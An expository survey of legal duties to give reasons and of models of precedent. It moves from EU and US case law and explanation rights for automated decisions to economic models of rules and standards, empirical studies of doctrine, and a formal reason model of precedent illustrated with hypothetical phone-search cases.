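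Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state the reasons they are based on. The EU's courts read this as requiring an institution to explain its reasoning clearly enough for the person affected to understand it and for a court to review it. The institution does not have to discuss every fact and argument. Incorrect reasons can still satisfy Article 296, because an error in them is a separate ground for challenging the act's legality.

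In a 1975 case about a cartel of Belgian wallpaper manufacturers, the EU's Court of Justice connected this duty to past practice. The European Commission may explain a decision briefly if it fits a well-established line of decisions, for example by referring to them. If the decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones, the Commission must set out its reasoning. Similarly, in English planning law, an inspector may disagree with a colleague's earlier decision in a comparable case, but must take the importance of consistency into account and explain the departure. Earlier decisions in these two systems do not bind as a higher court's precedent would, but the duty to explain departures gives them some force. It also allows an outsider who knows the earlier decisions to check whether a departure from them has been explained.

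Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also includes a right to a reasoned judgment, though its text does not mention reasons. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant had argued that his landlord's claim came too late, and the Spanish appeal court ruled for the landlord without addressing the point. The European Court of Human Rights could not tell whether the judges had overlooked the argument or rejected it, so it found a violation. Courts do not have to answer every argument in detail, but they must address any that could decide the case.

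Juries are the obvious difficulty for a duty to give reasons. A Belgian jury convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering the politician André Cools. The presiding judge had asked the jurors 32 questions about eight defendants, but only four questions concerned Taxquet. The answers did not reveal which evidence had persuaded the jurors or how his part differed from the others'. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber accepted that juries need not give reasons, but held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Other safeguards must therefore make up for the missing reasons, such as directions from the judge, precise questions or a right of appeal. The Court ruled against Belgium because its safeguards were insufficient. Such safeguards help a defendant understand a conviction but do much less to create precedent, since a later jury still has no earlier jury's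 reasons to follow.

### One refusal, made twice

The main American case on agencies' reasons is SEC v. Chenery, which involved the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises American securities markets. In the late 1930s, a utility company called Federal Water Service needed the SEC's approval to reorganise. While its plans were pending, its president, C. T. Chenery, and other managers bought preferred shares in the company. They wanted to convert them into shares of the new company on the same terms as other preferred shareholders.

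The SEC refused to approve the reorganisation unless the managers gave up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said the courts had already settled that people in positions of trust may not trade in this way, though it did not accuse the managers of fraud.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that those court decisions had not established the rule the SEC drew from them. The SEC's lawyers offered a better ground, the agency's long experience of what managers may do during reorganisations, but the SEC had not relied on that experience when it refused. Justice Felix Frankfurter held that an agency's order stands or falls on the grounds the agency gave for it. He accepted that an appeals court can uphold a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong legal reason, because the court can supply the right reason itself, but he held that it cannot make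 a policy judgment that Congress left to the agency.

So the case went back to the SEC, which refused the managers again. This time it explained that people who control a reorganisation's timing and terms have too much opportunity to profit from it, whatever their intentions. The Supreme Court upheld the second refusal in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson complained in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had struck down four years earlier.

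Chenery and his colleagues gained nothing from the litigation, which mostly benefited others. The SEC's first refusal misdescribed existing law, while its second announced a policy that other managers could read, plan around and challenge. The 1947 decision also allowed the SEC to make that policy while deciding a case, without first issuing a general regulation. American agencies can therefore make rules through individual decisions, much as courts do. This put Chenery and his colleagues at a disadvantage, because they learned of the policy only when the SEC applied it to them.

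### Reasons that come too late

An official who loses in court has an incentive to offer a better reason for the decision afterwards. The leading recent ruling on whether courts should accept such a reason is the US Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a programme for people who had come to the United States as children. It protected some 700,000 of them from deportation for two years at a time and let them apply for permission to work. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, issued a memorandum ending DACA on the sole ground that the programme was illegal.

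Federal courts in California, New York and Washington, D.C., ruled against Duke. The judge in Washington gave the department 90 days to explain more fully why it considered DACA illegal. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a new memorandum that left the original decision in place. She repeated that DACA was illegal and added that it was at least legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons to end it, such as leaving this kind of relief to Congress.

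Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the department could either explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision on any grounds, following whatever procedure a new decision required. Nielsen had chosen the first option, so she could elaborate on illegality but could not add the other grounds, which were not in Duke's memorandum.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that a new decision would have been an idle formality. He also argued that the ban on late reasons applies to the government's lawyers, not to Nielsen, who was the responsible official. Roberts answered that timing matters, whoever gives the reasons. If an agency can change its reasons during a lawsuit, the people suing it have to chase "a moving target", and the public cannot tell a real ground from a convenient one. A new decision might have required little procedure. Wolfman (2021), in *Department of Homeland Security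 v. Regents of the University of California*, notes that the Obama administration had itself created DACA by memorandum, with no public comment. That supports Kavanaugh's complaint, but it also makes it harder to excuse the department for not making a new decision.

The US Supreme Court then held that Duke's own reason did not justify the whole decision. Even if work permits and other benefits were illegal, that did not explain why the department should also end the protection from deportation. She had also failed to consider the people who had started degrees, careers and businesses in reliance on the programme. The department could have decided that other concerns outweighed these people's interests, but it had to address those interests.

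Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, defended the Court's refusal to consider the later reasons, though he had co-written a brief for some of the challengers. Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won’t Save Us from Trump*, doubted that the victory would last, since the department could try again with better paperwork. The department had already stopped accepting new applicants that July and shortened renewals to one year while it reconsidered. A federal judge then found that the acting secretary who ordered this did not lawfully hold his post, and DACA outlasted the administration. The delay helped people who kept their permits, but a government with more time could probably have ended the programme with reasons that satisfied the Court.

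English courts also restrict reasons given after a decision. In *Ex parte Ermakov*, a 1995 housing case, the Court of Appeal held that an official may generally use later evidence to clarify the reasons in a decision letter, but not to replace them. EU institutions likewise cannot usually save a decision issued without reasons by explaining it for the first time in court.

Following these rules does not prove that an agency's original reason was sincere. In 2019, according to Lawfare, Roberts found that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was a pretext. Courts seldom get evidence strong enough for such a finding. The ban on late reasons prevents an agency from changing its account after a challenge, but a court may still accept a false account given on time.

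### The case against full reasons

Giving reasons takes time. A trial would stall if the judge had to explain every "sustained" and "overruled", and the Supreme Court could not give reasons for each of the thousands of cases it declines every year. Cohen (2015), in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, argues that giving reasons often conflicts with efficiency, sincerity and clear guidance, so courts have to balance them. The best answer to the efficiency problem is to require more explanation when a decision is new. Under the wallpaper case, the Commission can decide a familiar case by pointing to earlier decisions and save its effort for departures from them. This works only if the earlier decisions were properly reasoned.

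Judges who decide cases together face the conflict between sincerity and guidance. Three judges may agree that a claimant should win but disagree about why. If they sign one opinion, some may have to endorse reasoning they doubt, or they may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. If they write separately, each can state their own reasons exactly. According to a speech published by the UK Supreme Court, all seven judges of Australia's High Court would sometimes write self-contained judgments in the same appeal, each restating the facts. Lawyers then had to work out what, if anything, a majority had agreed on.

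Critics of a strict duty of honesty warn that it would strain relations between judges and produce more fractured decisions. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Micah Schwartzman responds with a weaker duty, under which judges should believe the public justification they give but need not disclose everything that influenced them. Judges could then compromise over what to include, but they could not sign an argument they thought wrong.

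Even that may ask for more than judges deliver. The Legal Realists, a group of mainly American scholars in the early twentieth century, argued that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. On this view an opinion is itself a kind of after-the-fact reason, which seems awkward for a legal system that forbids them to agencies. But the *Chenery* rule does not require an official to have reasoned in the order the document suggests. It requires the official to commit to a ground when the decision issues. Later deciders can follow that ground, and outsiders can check whether they do, even if something else first persuaded the judge. The outsiders' predictions will suffer, however, if the hidden influence continues to matter in later cases. (Language models raise the same concern under the name of faithfulness.)

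A court that gives a broad reason commits itself in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee, so it may prefer to say little. The commitment is only presumptive, however, and the court can later distinguish the case or explain why the reason does not extend so far. Reasons that say too little seem a more serious risk for people who want to contest decisions. If officials learn that giving specific reasons makes them more likely to lose in court, they may use stock phrases that are hard to challenge. Adequacy tests such as Lord Brown's are meant to prevent this, but a reviewing judge who accepts brief reasons will sometimes accept empty ones.

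Giving reasons may also help the people who receive them less than its defenders hope. Cohen concludes from her work on French immigration litigation that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular benefit, because much depends on how decision-makers understand the task. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, note that writing reasons is commonly expected to make judges deliberate more carefully, an expectation researchers have tested in experiments.

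### European duties to explain automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Where it allows them, it generally gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the result. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had applied to her data, clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. MLex's *Individuals must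 get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. A scoring firm cannot avoid these duties just by leaving the final refusal to its customer. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

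Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. A person significantly affected by such a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, public benefits and helping judges apply the law. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. But an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so its date appears unchanged. But the provisions that define high-risk systems also seem to be postponed, so it is doubtful that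 anyone can use the right before December 2027. Both laws give the explanation to the person who asks for it but do not require anyone to publish it, so the next applicant may have no earlier explanation to cite.

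## Economic models of hardening standards, and statistical tests of them

Economists who study legal standards start from the difference between published and private reasons. When a court publishes its reasons, anyone with a similar problem can use them, while a firm that explains a decision privately to one applicant has to do much the same work for the next. Working out what a vague standard requires costs money, so these economists ask who should pay for it and when, and whether the law improves as decisions accumulate.

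### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* compares the two forms by what they cost to write and to use. Lawmakers who write a speed limit have to study roads and accidents first, which takes more effort than writing "drive reasonably". Afterwards the speed limit is cheaper to use, because drivers, lawyers and judges can look up the answer. Let W be the cost of writing the law, C the cost of each use, and n the number of uses. The rule is cheaper overall if

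W(rule) + n × C(rule) < W(standard) + n × C(standard),

which is the same as

n > [W(rule) − W(standard)] ÷ [C(standard) − C(rule)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $200,000 to write and $500 per use, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $2,500 per use. The rule costs $180,000 more to write but saves $2,000 per use, so it breaks even at 90 uses.

A use is any occasion on which someone has to work out what the law requires, including when a driver decides how fast to go. So n can be very large even for a law that rarely reaches court. For unusual accidents, n is very small because each accident differs from the last. Lawmakers would waste money writing a rule for each one, which is one economic reason negligence law still relies on reasonable care.

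The formula assumes that a rule and a standard lead to the same results. Kaplow compared them this way because a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like, so comparing a crude rule with a careful standard would be unfair. But real rules are often crude. If the rule in the example gives the wrong answer once in 100 uses, and each mistake does $50,000 of harm, that adds $500 to the average cost per use and raises the break-even point from 90 to 120. Standards produce mistakes too, because drivers misjudge what a court will think and courts misjudge the facts.

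### When the first cases pay

Kaplow also saw that binding precedent changes the comparison by making a standard work more like a rule. Suppose that five hard-fought cases, costing $40,000 each, settle what the standard in the example means. People can then use those decisions as cheaply as a rule.

| Number of uses | Rule written in advance | Standard, decided afresh each time | Standard with precedent |
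|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $210,000 | $70,000 | $227,500 |
| 90 | $245,000 | $245,000 | $262,500 |
| 1,000 | $700,000 | $2,520,000 | $717,500 |

With 1,000 uses, precedent achieves nearly all the savings of a rule. With 20 uses it is the most expensive of the three, so a court has an economic reason to decide a question narrowly if it expects the question to come up rarely. The table also leaves out an advantage of waiting, which is that courts spend effort only on questions somebody raises, while a legislature has to guess which questions will matter and may write rules for situations that never occur.

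Waiting also has drawbacks that the table omits. People who act before the first decision have no guidance, as C. T. Chenery found when the SEC announced its policy by applying it to him. The parties to the first cases also pay for a precedent that mostly benefits others. They will often settle if that costs less than a trial and appeal, and then the case sets no precedent. An insurer or government agency that expects a thousand similar claims can instead fight the cases it is likely to win and settle the ones that might set a bad precedent, as the legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974. The resulting rules may then favour whoever goes to court most often.

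### A model of biased judges

Kaplow's comparison leaves largely open whether courts make good rules. In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) built a model to answer that question without assuming that judges are wise or neutral. The judges in the model are biased, find it tiresome to change the law, and change it by distinguishing precedents. In the paper's example, an unleashed dog bites someone, and the court must decide whether the owner was negligent and must pay.

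Whether a dog should be leashed depends on how aggressive it is and how crowded the place is. Each is measured from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. A leash is worth the trouble if the two numbers add up to at least 1. So even a golden retriever should be on a leash in a playground, while a pit bull can run free in an empty forest. An ideal law would make owners liable exactly when the sum is at least 1.

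In the first case, the parties raise only the dog's temperament. The judge may rule only on facts they have raised, so she picks a threshold, A, and makes the owners of more aggressive dogs liable. Because her rule ignores location, some owners who should have used a leash escape liability, in A²/2 of all situations, and some who did not need one are held liable, in (1 − A)²/2. If A is 1/2, each kind of mistake occurs in an eighth of situations, so the rule is wrong in a quarter of them.

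The judge's choice of A depends on her bias. If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, she chooses 1/2. If she thinks penalising a blameless owner is twice as bad as excusing a careless one, she chooses 2/3.

In a later case, somebody raises the location. The second judge has to keep the first judge's threshold, A, but he can add location to the rule by setting two levels of crowding, one for dogs below A and one for dogs above it. If both judges are even-handed, the owner of a gentle dog is liable above a crowding level of 3/4, and the owner of an aggressive dog above 1/4. That rule is wrong in an eighth of situations, half as many as before.

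Now suppose both judges are biased. The first favours owners and sets the threshold A at 2/3. Her rule is wrong in 28% of situations, and most of its mistakes excuse careless owners. The second judge favours victims just as strongly and would have set A at 1/3. He keeps her threshold and sets the crowding levels at 5/9 for gentle dogs and 1/9 for aggressive ones. The combined rule is wrong in only 15% of situations, although most of its mistakes now penalise blameless owners.

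This happens with any pair of judges in the model. If B is the threshold that the second judge would have chosen in the first case, the share of situations that the combined rule gets wrong is

½ × [A² + (1 − A)²] × [B² + (1 − B)²].

The part before the last bracket is the error of the first rule. The last bracket is never more than 1, so adding the second fact never increases the total number of mistakes. If the second judge is completely one-sided, the bracket equals 1 and the number of mistakes stays the same.

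This result assumes that judges dislike every mistake, even one that helps the side they favour. A judge who only wanted dog owners to win could set both crowding levels at the maximum, which would abolish liability while formally respecting the precedent. Gennaioli and Shleifer say that they do not model such favouritism.

Changing the law also takes effort from the second judge, such as writing a longer opinion and persuading colleagues. He distinguishes the precedent only if he gains enough from replacing the first judge's bias with his own and making the rule more accurate. In the example above, the judge who favours victims gains about twice as much from changing the rule as a judge with the first judge's bias would. The model therefore predicts that the law will change more, and take more facts into account, in areas where judges disagree more strongly.

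### Better on average, seldom the best

A particular change can still do harm. For example, one judge might make every owner liable, and a second, with the opposite bias, might then use location to excuse every owner. The law would be no more accurate, and if unleashed dogs do more harm than unnecessary leashes, society would be worse off. But in the model the opposite sequence is just as likely. Averaged over all possible sequences, the biases cancel out and the benefit of the additional fact remains, provided that judges find it easy enough to change the law. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo Theorem, because Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another.

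The averaging works because the second judge comes from the same mix of judges as the first. If new appointments shift the courts towards judges whose mistakes are more harmful, later decisions could make the law worse on average. An AI enforcer that used one model everywhere would resemble a court system in which every judge has the same bias. According to the formula, it would still make fewer mistakes as it took account of more facts. But the proportion of mistakes favouring each side would not change, because no judge with a different bias would decide later cases.

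The law can improve on average much more easily than it can reach the best rule available. In the model, it reaches that rule only if all judges are unbiased, changing the law is easy, and the two kinds of mistake do equal harm. The last condition is needed because the best rule an early judge could make can still limit later judges. Suppose an unnecessary leash does society twice as much harm as a missing one. An unbiased first judge who knows only about temperament is right to set A, the threshold for temperament, at 2/3. Once location enters the law, the best threshold for temperament is 1/2, but precedent has already fixed it at 2/3.

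In the model, overruling brings no such improvement. A judge who overrules replaces the old threshold with the one he prefers, without adding a new fact for courts to consider, and the next judge may move it back. This supports courts' usual preference for distinguishing precedents over overruling them, but the model doesn't allow for the fact that real courts sometimes overrule because they have learned something.

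The model also makes simplifying assumptions that matter for testing it. Judges decide alone, no one settles out of court, and only two facts are relevant. Once the law takes both facts into account, it never changes again. Real disputes involve more facts, but the model suggests that the law should eventually settle in a field where the relevant facts stay the same.

### Building disputes in state courts

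Shleifer and two co-authors, one of them the federal appeals judge Richard Posner, chose American construction disputes as such a field because building methods changed little over the period and differ little between states. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tracks the economic loss rule in these disputes, which stops people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. If a builder installs windows carelessly and the rain comes in, the owner cannot sue in negligence for the cost of refitting them, though she may be able to sue for breach of contract. If the rain ruins her furniture, the rule no longer stops her from suing in negligence.

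The law here started as a rule, so the researchers tested whether its exceptions would become settled. They read every state appellate decision they could find from 1970 to 2005, 461 in total, and recorded whether the court had applied the rule or an exception. Most states accept certain exceptions, such as those for fraud and for damage to other property. The researchers called other exceptions idiosyncratic because some courts accept them and others reject them. Colorado's courts, for instance, hold that builders owe homeowners a duty of care regardless of any contract, while a Utah court rejected that duty in a very similar case. If the law were settling, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer.

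For about 25 years they did, and by the mid-1990s courts relied on them in only about 10% of cases, but then the share rose again. Niblett and colleagues say they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written the paper ten years earlier. Over the whole period, courts applied the rule in 63% of cases, a widely accepted exception in 25% and an idiosyncratic one in 12%.

States also moved in different directions, with exceptions becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida. Courts in New York made exceptions in 16% of cases and courts in California in 53%. The researchers found that the variation was not explained by regional differences, economic growth, judges' politics or the way states choose their judges.

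They had more success explaining some of the change over time. As courts blocked negligence claims, plaintiffs turned to claims such as fraud, which the rule allows. This accounts for part of the later rise in the widely accepted exceptions, but not for the rise in the idiosyncratic ones. The idiosyncratic exceptions were mostly arguments that other courts had already considered and rejected, so it is hard to attribute their rise to the discovery of new relevant facts, as the dog-bite model would. But an exception that courts elsewhere have already considered may still be new to the state that adopts it.

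Sympathy may have played a part. Courts used idiosyncratic exceptions in about 18% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a stronger defendant, but in only 7% of cases between two strong parties. But the figure was also about 18% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, although there were only 34 such cases. Experience seems to have mattered too. In states with more than ten decisions, courts used idiosyncratic exceptions more often in the first ten than in later ones. Even so, about three-quarters of the idiosyncratic exceptions after 1997 came from states with at least ten cases, so inexperience cannot explain the whole rise.

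The study also shows how hard it is to measure the influence of a non-binding precedent. In 1986 the US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in a shipping case, *East River*, which state courts were free to ignore. State courts that later cited *East River* ruled against the plaintiff 76% of the time, compared with 63% for those that did not. The decision may have persuaded some of them, but a court that had already decided against the plaintiff also had good reason to cite it. The researchers found no sign that *East River* sped up the law's movement towards the rule.

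The evidence that the law became unsettled after the mid-1990s is only suggestive. It rests largely on 57 decisions spread over 36 years, and the rise in idiosyncratic exceptions between 1995 and 2005 is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The rise is significant on a broader measure, which adds 61 cases in which a court accepted an idiosyncratic exception in principle but found that it did not fit the facts. The database also missed many early cases that did not mention the rule by name.

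The courts may also have had good reasons that the coding could not capture. Niblett and colleagues concede this but point out that judges dissented in 19% of the cases that used an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that used a widely accepted one. If the facts had plainly justified the idiosyncratic exceptions, the judges in those cases would probably have agreed more often. The study also looked for convergence across the whole country, so a builder who works only in Colorado may face settled law even though the study found none nationally. Its results are evidence against the idea that the law settles, but they do not test the Cardozo Theorem, because the study did not measure whether outcomes improved.

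### Which factors decide trademark cases

Counting can also show whether a standard has become more rule-like than it looks. A company infringes a trademark if its mark is likely to confuse consumers. American federal courts are supposed to judge this by weighing a list of factors together, often about eight. To test whether judges use the whole list, the law professor Barton Beebe coded 331 federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 for *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement* (2006).

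A few factors decided most cases. The most important was the similarity of the two marks, and trademark owners lost when the judge found that this factor counted against them. If the judge found that the defendant had meant to confuse people, the owner nearly always won. Findings on the less important factors tended to match the overall result, which Beebe described as a stampede. Daryl Lim's *Trademark Confusion Revealed* (2022) also found that courts saved effort by analysing only a handful of factors, so the pattern extended beyond the five years that Beebe studied.

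One explanation is that judges have informally turned the list into a short rule, much as Harlan thought had happened to the special circumstances test before *Gideon*. But the same judge decides both the case and how similar the marks are, so a judge who has already concluded that consumers would be confused may then describe the marks as similar. The factor would then match the result perfectly without having caused it. An outsider would learn from Beebe's study which argument to concentrate on, but could still be unsure how the judge will see the two marks.

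The construction and trademark studies fit Schauer's claim that rules and standards converge. A fairly strict rule in construction cases acquired exceptions, and an open-ended test in trademark cases came to depend on a few facts. But the studies cover only two areas of law, and neither was chosen to test the claim.

### Whether cases mislead the judges who make rules

The models and counts above mostly leave out how disputes reach a court. Schauer (2005), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argued that a real dispute may mislead a judge more than it helps her make a good rule, because her rule will govern many future situations and the one in front of her seems more typical of them than it is. Lawyers have traditionally thought that a real dispute helps, because the judge sees the people and problems that the rule will affect.

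Schauer drew on psychological research into mental shortcuts. People overestimate how common something is when a vivid example comes easily to mind. They stay too close to the first figure they are given, and they overlook whatever the initial description of a problem leaves out. A judge also wants to treat the two parties fairly, so she may choose the rule that gives the right result for them and pay less attention to its effect on other people. Holmes warned in 1904 that great cases make bad law, but he regarded such cases as exceptional. Schauer saw the same danger in ordinary cases. Holmes's rule for railway crossings, which suited Goodman's accident but not Pokora's, may be an example of this danger.

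The way disputes reach court makes this worse. Suppose a rule gives the right answer for 9,900 of every 10,000 people. If 50 of the 100 people it treats badly go to court, and only 50 of the other 9,900 do, judges will see the rule fail half the time. They may then add an exception that the rule hardly needed. Schauer also described the opposite danger. When a rule is clear but bad, the parties know who would win, so they settle and no court reviews the rule.

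The economists Paul Rubin and George Priest were more optimistic about which cases reach court. Writing separately in 1977, they argued that bad rules cause larger losses, so people challenge them more often and courts eventually replace them. Both arguments are plausible, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how certain the parties are about the outcome and how much they stand to lose. The construction study does not show the steady elimination of bad rules that Rubin and Priest would predict.

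Schauer suggested that courts should decide the first cases on narrow grounds and announce a general rule only after they have seen enough disputes to know the range of situations. He would also relax the requirement that American federal courts decide only live disputes. His advice to start narrowly is slightly at odds with his reply to Sunstein that the Supreme Court owes lower courts more guidance. The two positions are compatible if the Court waits at first and then gives clear guidance, but a court that hears few cases on any subject may wait a long time. He did not conclude that legislatures make better rules, since they also react to vivid events.

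Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepted most of this but replied that the ordinary habits of common-law judges partly correct the problem. A judge who has to look for precedents will read about other disputes before she decides her own case. If she is tempted to change a rule because it works badly in that case, she will usually come across at least one other where it worked well. Reading the precedents helps even if she follows none of them.

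The search for analogies does the same when no precedent applies. In one of Sherwin's examples, a court has to decide whether part of a cave belongs to the owner of the land above it or the owner of the entrance. Earlier cases gave underground minerals to the owner of the surface. Sherwin doubts that the likeness between caves and minerals proves anything by itself, since what matters is whether it makes sense to give everything underground to the surface owner. But comparing the two makes the judge think about more than one kind of underground property. The judge is also likely to extend the law only slightly, which limits the damage if the decision is wrong.

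Sherwin argued this without data. The construction study gives it slight support, since courts with more experience of the economic loss rule used fewer idiosyncratic exceptions. One weakness is that precedents, like the present case, come from disputes that people thought worth fighting over. A judge who reads 20 of them still learns nothing about the thousands of people for whom the rule worked without a dispute. Sherwin also admitted that the benefit depends on judges habitually following precedents and drawing analogies without asking whether doing so is rational in each case. She thought a century of criticism had probably weakened this habit.

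### A directive for every situation

Anthony Niblett later worked with Anthony Casey on a proposal that would avoid many of these problems by abandoning both rules and standards. They argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that once prediction is easy enough, machines will be able to give people exact instructions, called microdirectives, for complying with the law in each situation. Lawmakers would set an objective, such as a balance between safety and travel time. A machine would then use data on past accidents to calculate the best speed for a particular driver on a particular road in the current weather, and a display in the car would show it.

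The machine changes both costs in Kaplow's formula. It is expensive to build, but it can then produce each further directive for almost nothing, and the driver needs no lawyer to understand "52 miles per hour". How often a situation occurs then hardly matters, because even one that occurs only once can have its own instruction. The law would be as clear as a rule when people act and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. The doctor driving to an emergency, whom a fixed limit would slow down, could get a higher limit.

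The argument is strongest where people agree on what to measure and can observe the results. It applies fairly well to road accidents but poorly to legal guarantees such as a fair trial or a reasonable search, because no instrument records whether a trial was fair. A machine could instead predict what judges would say, but it would learn the judges' biases, and it would learn from the cases that reached court, which Schauer worried are unrepresentative. If officials followed its directives and courts deferred to them, there would be few new human decisions to correct it.

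A second problem is predictability. A driver who depends on the display learns the speed limit only on the road, and so can't use it to plan tomorrow's journey. That may not matter much for driving, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to build a factory or sign a ten-year lease, who needs to know what the law will require later. An instruction that depends on hundreds of facts can change when any of them changes, or when an engineer updates the model. The operator could reduce this problem by giving people binding answers about planned situations in advance, as some tax authorities already do, but people could rely on those answers only as long as the facts stayed as described.

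Contesting a directive may be harder still. Someone who objects to a precedent can try to distinguish it, because the earlier court said what it considered relevant, but a bare directive comes without such an explanation. If the system used hundreds of facts, she cannot easily tell whether it left one out or gave it too little weight. She could run it again with one fact changed, which she could not do with a human judge, but that would show her only whether the fact affected the answer, not whether it should have.

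If her challenge succeeded, a reviewer could correct her directive alone, and then the next person in her position would have to bring the same challenge. For the correction to help that person too, somebody has to decide which later situations are similar enough for it to apply. Courts face the same question when they decide which later cases a precedent governs.

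## Logical models of what a precedent requires

Lawyers often disagree about which later cases a precedent governs. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have tried to answer the question precisely enough for a computer to check. They describe each decided case by the factors that favour each side, then work out which rulings in a new case would be compatible with the earlier decisions. The answer depends on what the earlier court is thought to have settled, and legal theorists disagree about this.

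### A rule, a result or a reason

Suppose a court upholds a police search of a phone because someone's life was in danger. There was also a risk that an accomplice would erase the phone remotely, and the officers read the owner's private messages.

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin would hold that the court has laid down a rule: police may search a phone if someone's life is in danger. Later courts must apply the rule whenever a life is in danger, unless they have the authority to overrule it and do so. They may not distinguish it, because adding an exception amounts to overruling part of the rule. This view offers certainty, since a rule that any later judge can amend doesn't settle much in advance. But it fits badly with what courts do. When a New York trial court distinguished *Riggs v. Palmer* in the Rasputin case, it did not claim to overrule the state's highest court.

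Under the result model, a precedent's force depends only on the facts and who won, not on what the court wrote. A precedent binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning it has all the factors that favored the winner and no additional factor favoring the loser. If the next search involves the same danger and the same reading of messages but no risk of erasure, the police have a slightly weaker case than in the first search, so the court may rule either way. Real cases seldom meet the condition for a precedent to bind under this model.

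Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, proposed a third account, the reason model, which binds later courts more than the result model and less than the rule model. On this account, the first court decided that its stated reason outweighed the opposing factors in the case. Later courts must accept that danger to life outweighed the reading of messages, but they may decide differently if a new factor favors the owner, because the first court never weighed it.

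Horty built on Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005), which argued that the usual accounts of rules cannot easily explain why courts may distinguish precedents. Lamond concluded that a precedent creates a special kind of reason for later decisions rather than a rule. On his account, later courts must treat the first court's balance of the reasons in its own case as correct. Horty turned that balance into a ranking that later courts can extend but not reverse.

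This also explained two limits on distinguishing that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz had described and that the trust case earlier illustrated. The later court may only add conditions to the old rule, and the amended rule must still produce the old result. These limits can look arbitrary, because it isn't obvious why a judge may improve a rule by narrowing it but not by rewriting it. Horty showed that the two limits allow exactly the decisions that keep the ranking consistent. His proof doesn't resolve Alexander and Sherwin's complaint about certainty, though, because how much guidance the reason model gives depends on how often new factors turn up.

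### How the reason model works

*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out the model in compact notation. In a slightly simplified version, a decided case is a triple (F, R, w), where F is the set of factors present, R is the court's reason, and w is the side that won. R is a set of factors in F that all favour w. L denotes the factors in F that favour the loser.

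The decision ranks R above L. It also ranks other sets of factors, because the winner's position would have been at least as good with more factors on its side or fewer against it. If A is a set of factors for the winner and B is a set of factors for the loser, then

A > B whenever R ⊆ A and B ⊆ L,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The result model is the special case in which R always includes every factor the winner had.

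A case base is inconsistent if one decision ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. Starting from a consistent case base, a court may decide a new case for either side and for any reason, as long as adding the decision keeps the case base consistent. If only one side can win consistently with the case base, precedent forces the outcome.

A reader can apply this test without writing out all the rankings. Two decisions for opposite sides conflict exactly when the facts of each case contain the whole of the other court's reason. Both reasons were then present in both cases, and the courts preferred different ones.

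### Four searches of a phone

In a hypothetical legal system, police may search a phone without a warrant only if the search is "reasonable". Two factors favor the police: someone's life was in danger (danger), and someone was about to erase the phone remotely (erasure). Two favor the phone's owner: the officers read private messages (messages), and they had time to get a warrant (time). Before any case is decided, precedent settles none of the nine combinations in which each side has at least one factor.

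| Case | Factors for the police | Factors for the owner | Ruling and reason | Combinations settled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | danger, erasure | messages | for the police, because of danger | 2 |
| Baker | danger | messages | for the police, because of danger | 2 |
| Castro | danger | messages, time | for the owner, because of time | 4 |
| Diaz | danger | time | must be for the owner | 4 |

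Adler is the case about the search described above. By relying on danger alone, the court ranked danger above messages, whether or not there is also a risk of erasure. This ranking settles two of the nine combinations.

The judge in Baker dislikes the police reading private messages and would prefer to rule for the owner. The only reason she could give is the presence of private messages, but ruling on that basis would rank messages above danger and contradict Adler. She therefore has to rule for the police, and her decision adds nothing to the ranking because Adler had already put danger above messages. Under the result model, she could have ruled for either side, because the police had a stronger case in Adler, where there was also a risk of erasure.

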